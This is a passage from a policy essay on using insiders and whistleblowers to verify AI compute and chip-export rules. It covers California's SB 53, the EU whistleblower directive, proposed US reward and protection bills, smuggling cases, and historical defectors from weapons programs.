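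The dispute was about pay, and nobody asked Samsung to stop supplying a particular customer or type of AI project. A general strike would have been a poor way to achieve that, because it reduces supply to hospitals as well as frontier developers. The settlement may have given workers a reason to oppose limits on AI, because a rule that reduced sales of AI memory would also reduce their bonuses. Under the deal, 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit goes to a special bonus, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung seals strike-averting wage deal amid bonus backlash*. The union estimates that memory workers could each receive around 600 million won (about $400,000) in 2026 if Samsung's profit reaches 300 trillion won.

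### What insiders can see

An inspector can count chips, read power meters and examine the logs an operator provides, but employees often know what the operator left out. An engineer may know that a job listed as video recommendation is training a language model, or that the company has split one run among three subsidiaries. A warehouse worker may know that the servers on the shelves are replicas. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors in smuggling cases of helping the smugglers, so an honest employee can also be a check on the inspection.

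Without such reports, officials may find out very late. According to Lawfare, it came to light that TSMC was making chips for Huawei only after TechInsights, a research firm, found that a Huawei processor appeared to be made by TSMC. TSMC then notified the US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. Staff at Sophgo, which placed the orders, could presumably have identified the real customer before the first delivery.

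Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, two of which are whistleblower programs and staff interviews. They consider both relatively simple and say whistleblower programs are ready to use, unlike most of the hardware they discuss. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims.

The main uncertainty is how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose 50 people know about a forbidden training run, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is:

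1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

With only five people, it falls to about 10%. A developer can exploit this by lying to most of the staff, but the engineers who run the job are hard to deceive.

### Protection from employers

California's SB 53 bars developers of models above its threshold from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

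The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would usually not cover a data center technician, a sales manager or a contractor. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but it is less useful for reporting a danger that no law forbids.

The European rules are broader. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former employees. If whistleblowers show that they suffered harm after making a report, the employer must prove that it had another reason for its actions. The Commission's AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

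Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report AI-related violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal a model, or substantial dangers to the public that a company had failed to address. Workers could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

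Even an invalid secrecy agreement can silence employees, because few will risk a lawsuit to test it. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped this condition in May 2024, after the terms became public. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent the reports it protects, and a 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The federal law matters for compute because the best evidence of an illegal training run would be logs the developer considers secret.

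None of these laws would have protected the Microsoft employees who occupied Smith's office, because a sit-in is not a report to an authority. Leaks to journalists also get little protection, although a press investigation led Microsoft to act. SB 53 does not cover such leaks, and the European directive covers them only in limited cases, such as when officials have failed to act on a report.

### Paying for tips

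The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations to BIS. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The fines would pay for the program. The House version covers fines above $1 million, lets people who are not US citizens claim rewards, and allows informants to sue employers who retaliate (PolicyRisk, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

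The Senate passed the bill without opposition in May 2026. It was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). It will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

Rewards on this scale could change an insider's decision. In the Taiwanese smuggling case, two Super Micro employees allegedly earned sales bonuses of less than $85,000 each. Even the smallest reward under the House bill would exceed $100,000. A tip that led to a fine as large as Applied Materials' $252 million would earn the informant between $25 million and $76 million.

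The bill follows a whistleblower program that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has run since 2011. IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief supporting the bill, credits that program with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Investigators might have found some of the same frauds without the program, so the total does not show how much it added. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) offers better evidence of the effect of rewards. Employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds it studied in health care, where informants can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

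Tips also create a lot of work. The SEC received more than 18,000 in fiscal 2023 and paid almost $600 million to just 68 people. If BIS received a twentieth as many, it would have to assess two or three a day. The bill could therefore overwhelm the bureau unless Congress also approves the extra staff the administration has requested.

Rewards would probably work best against established companies, because an informant receives a share only of what BIS collects, and BIS is unlikely to collect much from a shell company like Hao Global. Payment might also take years, since BIS took years to settle with Applied Materials. However, a warehouse worker in Malaysia could claim a reward, whereas an American ban on retaliation would be very hard to enforce against a Malaysian employer.

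### Informing on a government

An employee who reports a company can turn to the state for protection, but someone who reports a secret government project may have to flee the country. If fear of prison reduced each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 50 people would report would fall from 64% to about 5%.

People have sometimes taken that risk. In 1992, the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had secretly developed a new class of nerve agents while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Russia jailed him and put him on trial for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then handed UN inspectors a huge collection of documents it had withheld through four years of inspections. Kamel returned to Iraq the next year, and members of his clan killed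 him within days.

An AI agreement could offer informants asylum for their families, money held abroad and a way to report without going through their own government. Baker and colleagues favor private reports on narrowly defined subjects, which would make it easier for a government to accept the program without exposing its other secrets. Inspectors could also interview everyone at a site, so that the authorities could not single anyone out for having spoken to inspectors.

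Iraq shows how far a government can weaken such measures. In 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Many refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. They may have feared punishment or wanted proof that they had revealed nothing, and the inspectors could not reliably tell which.
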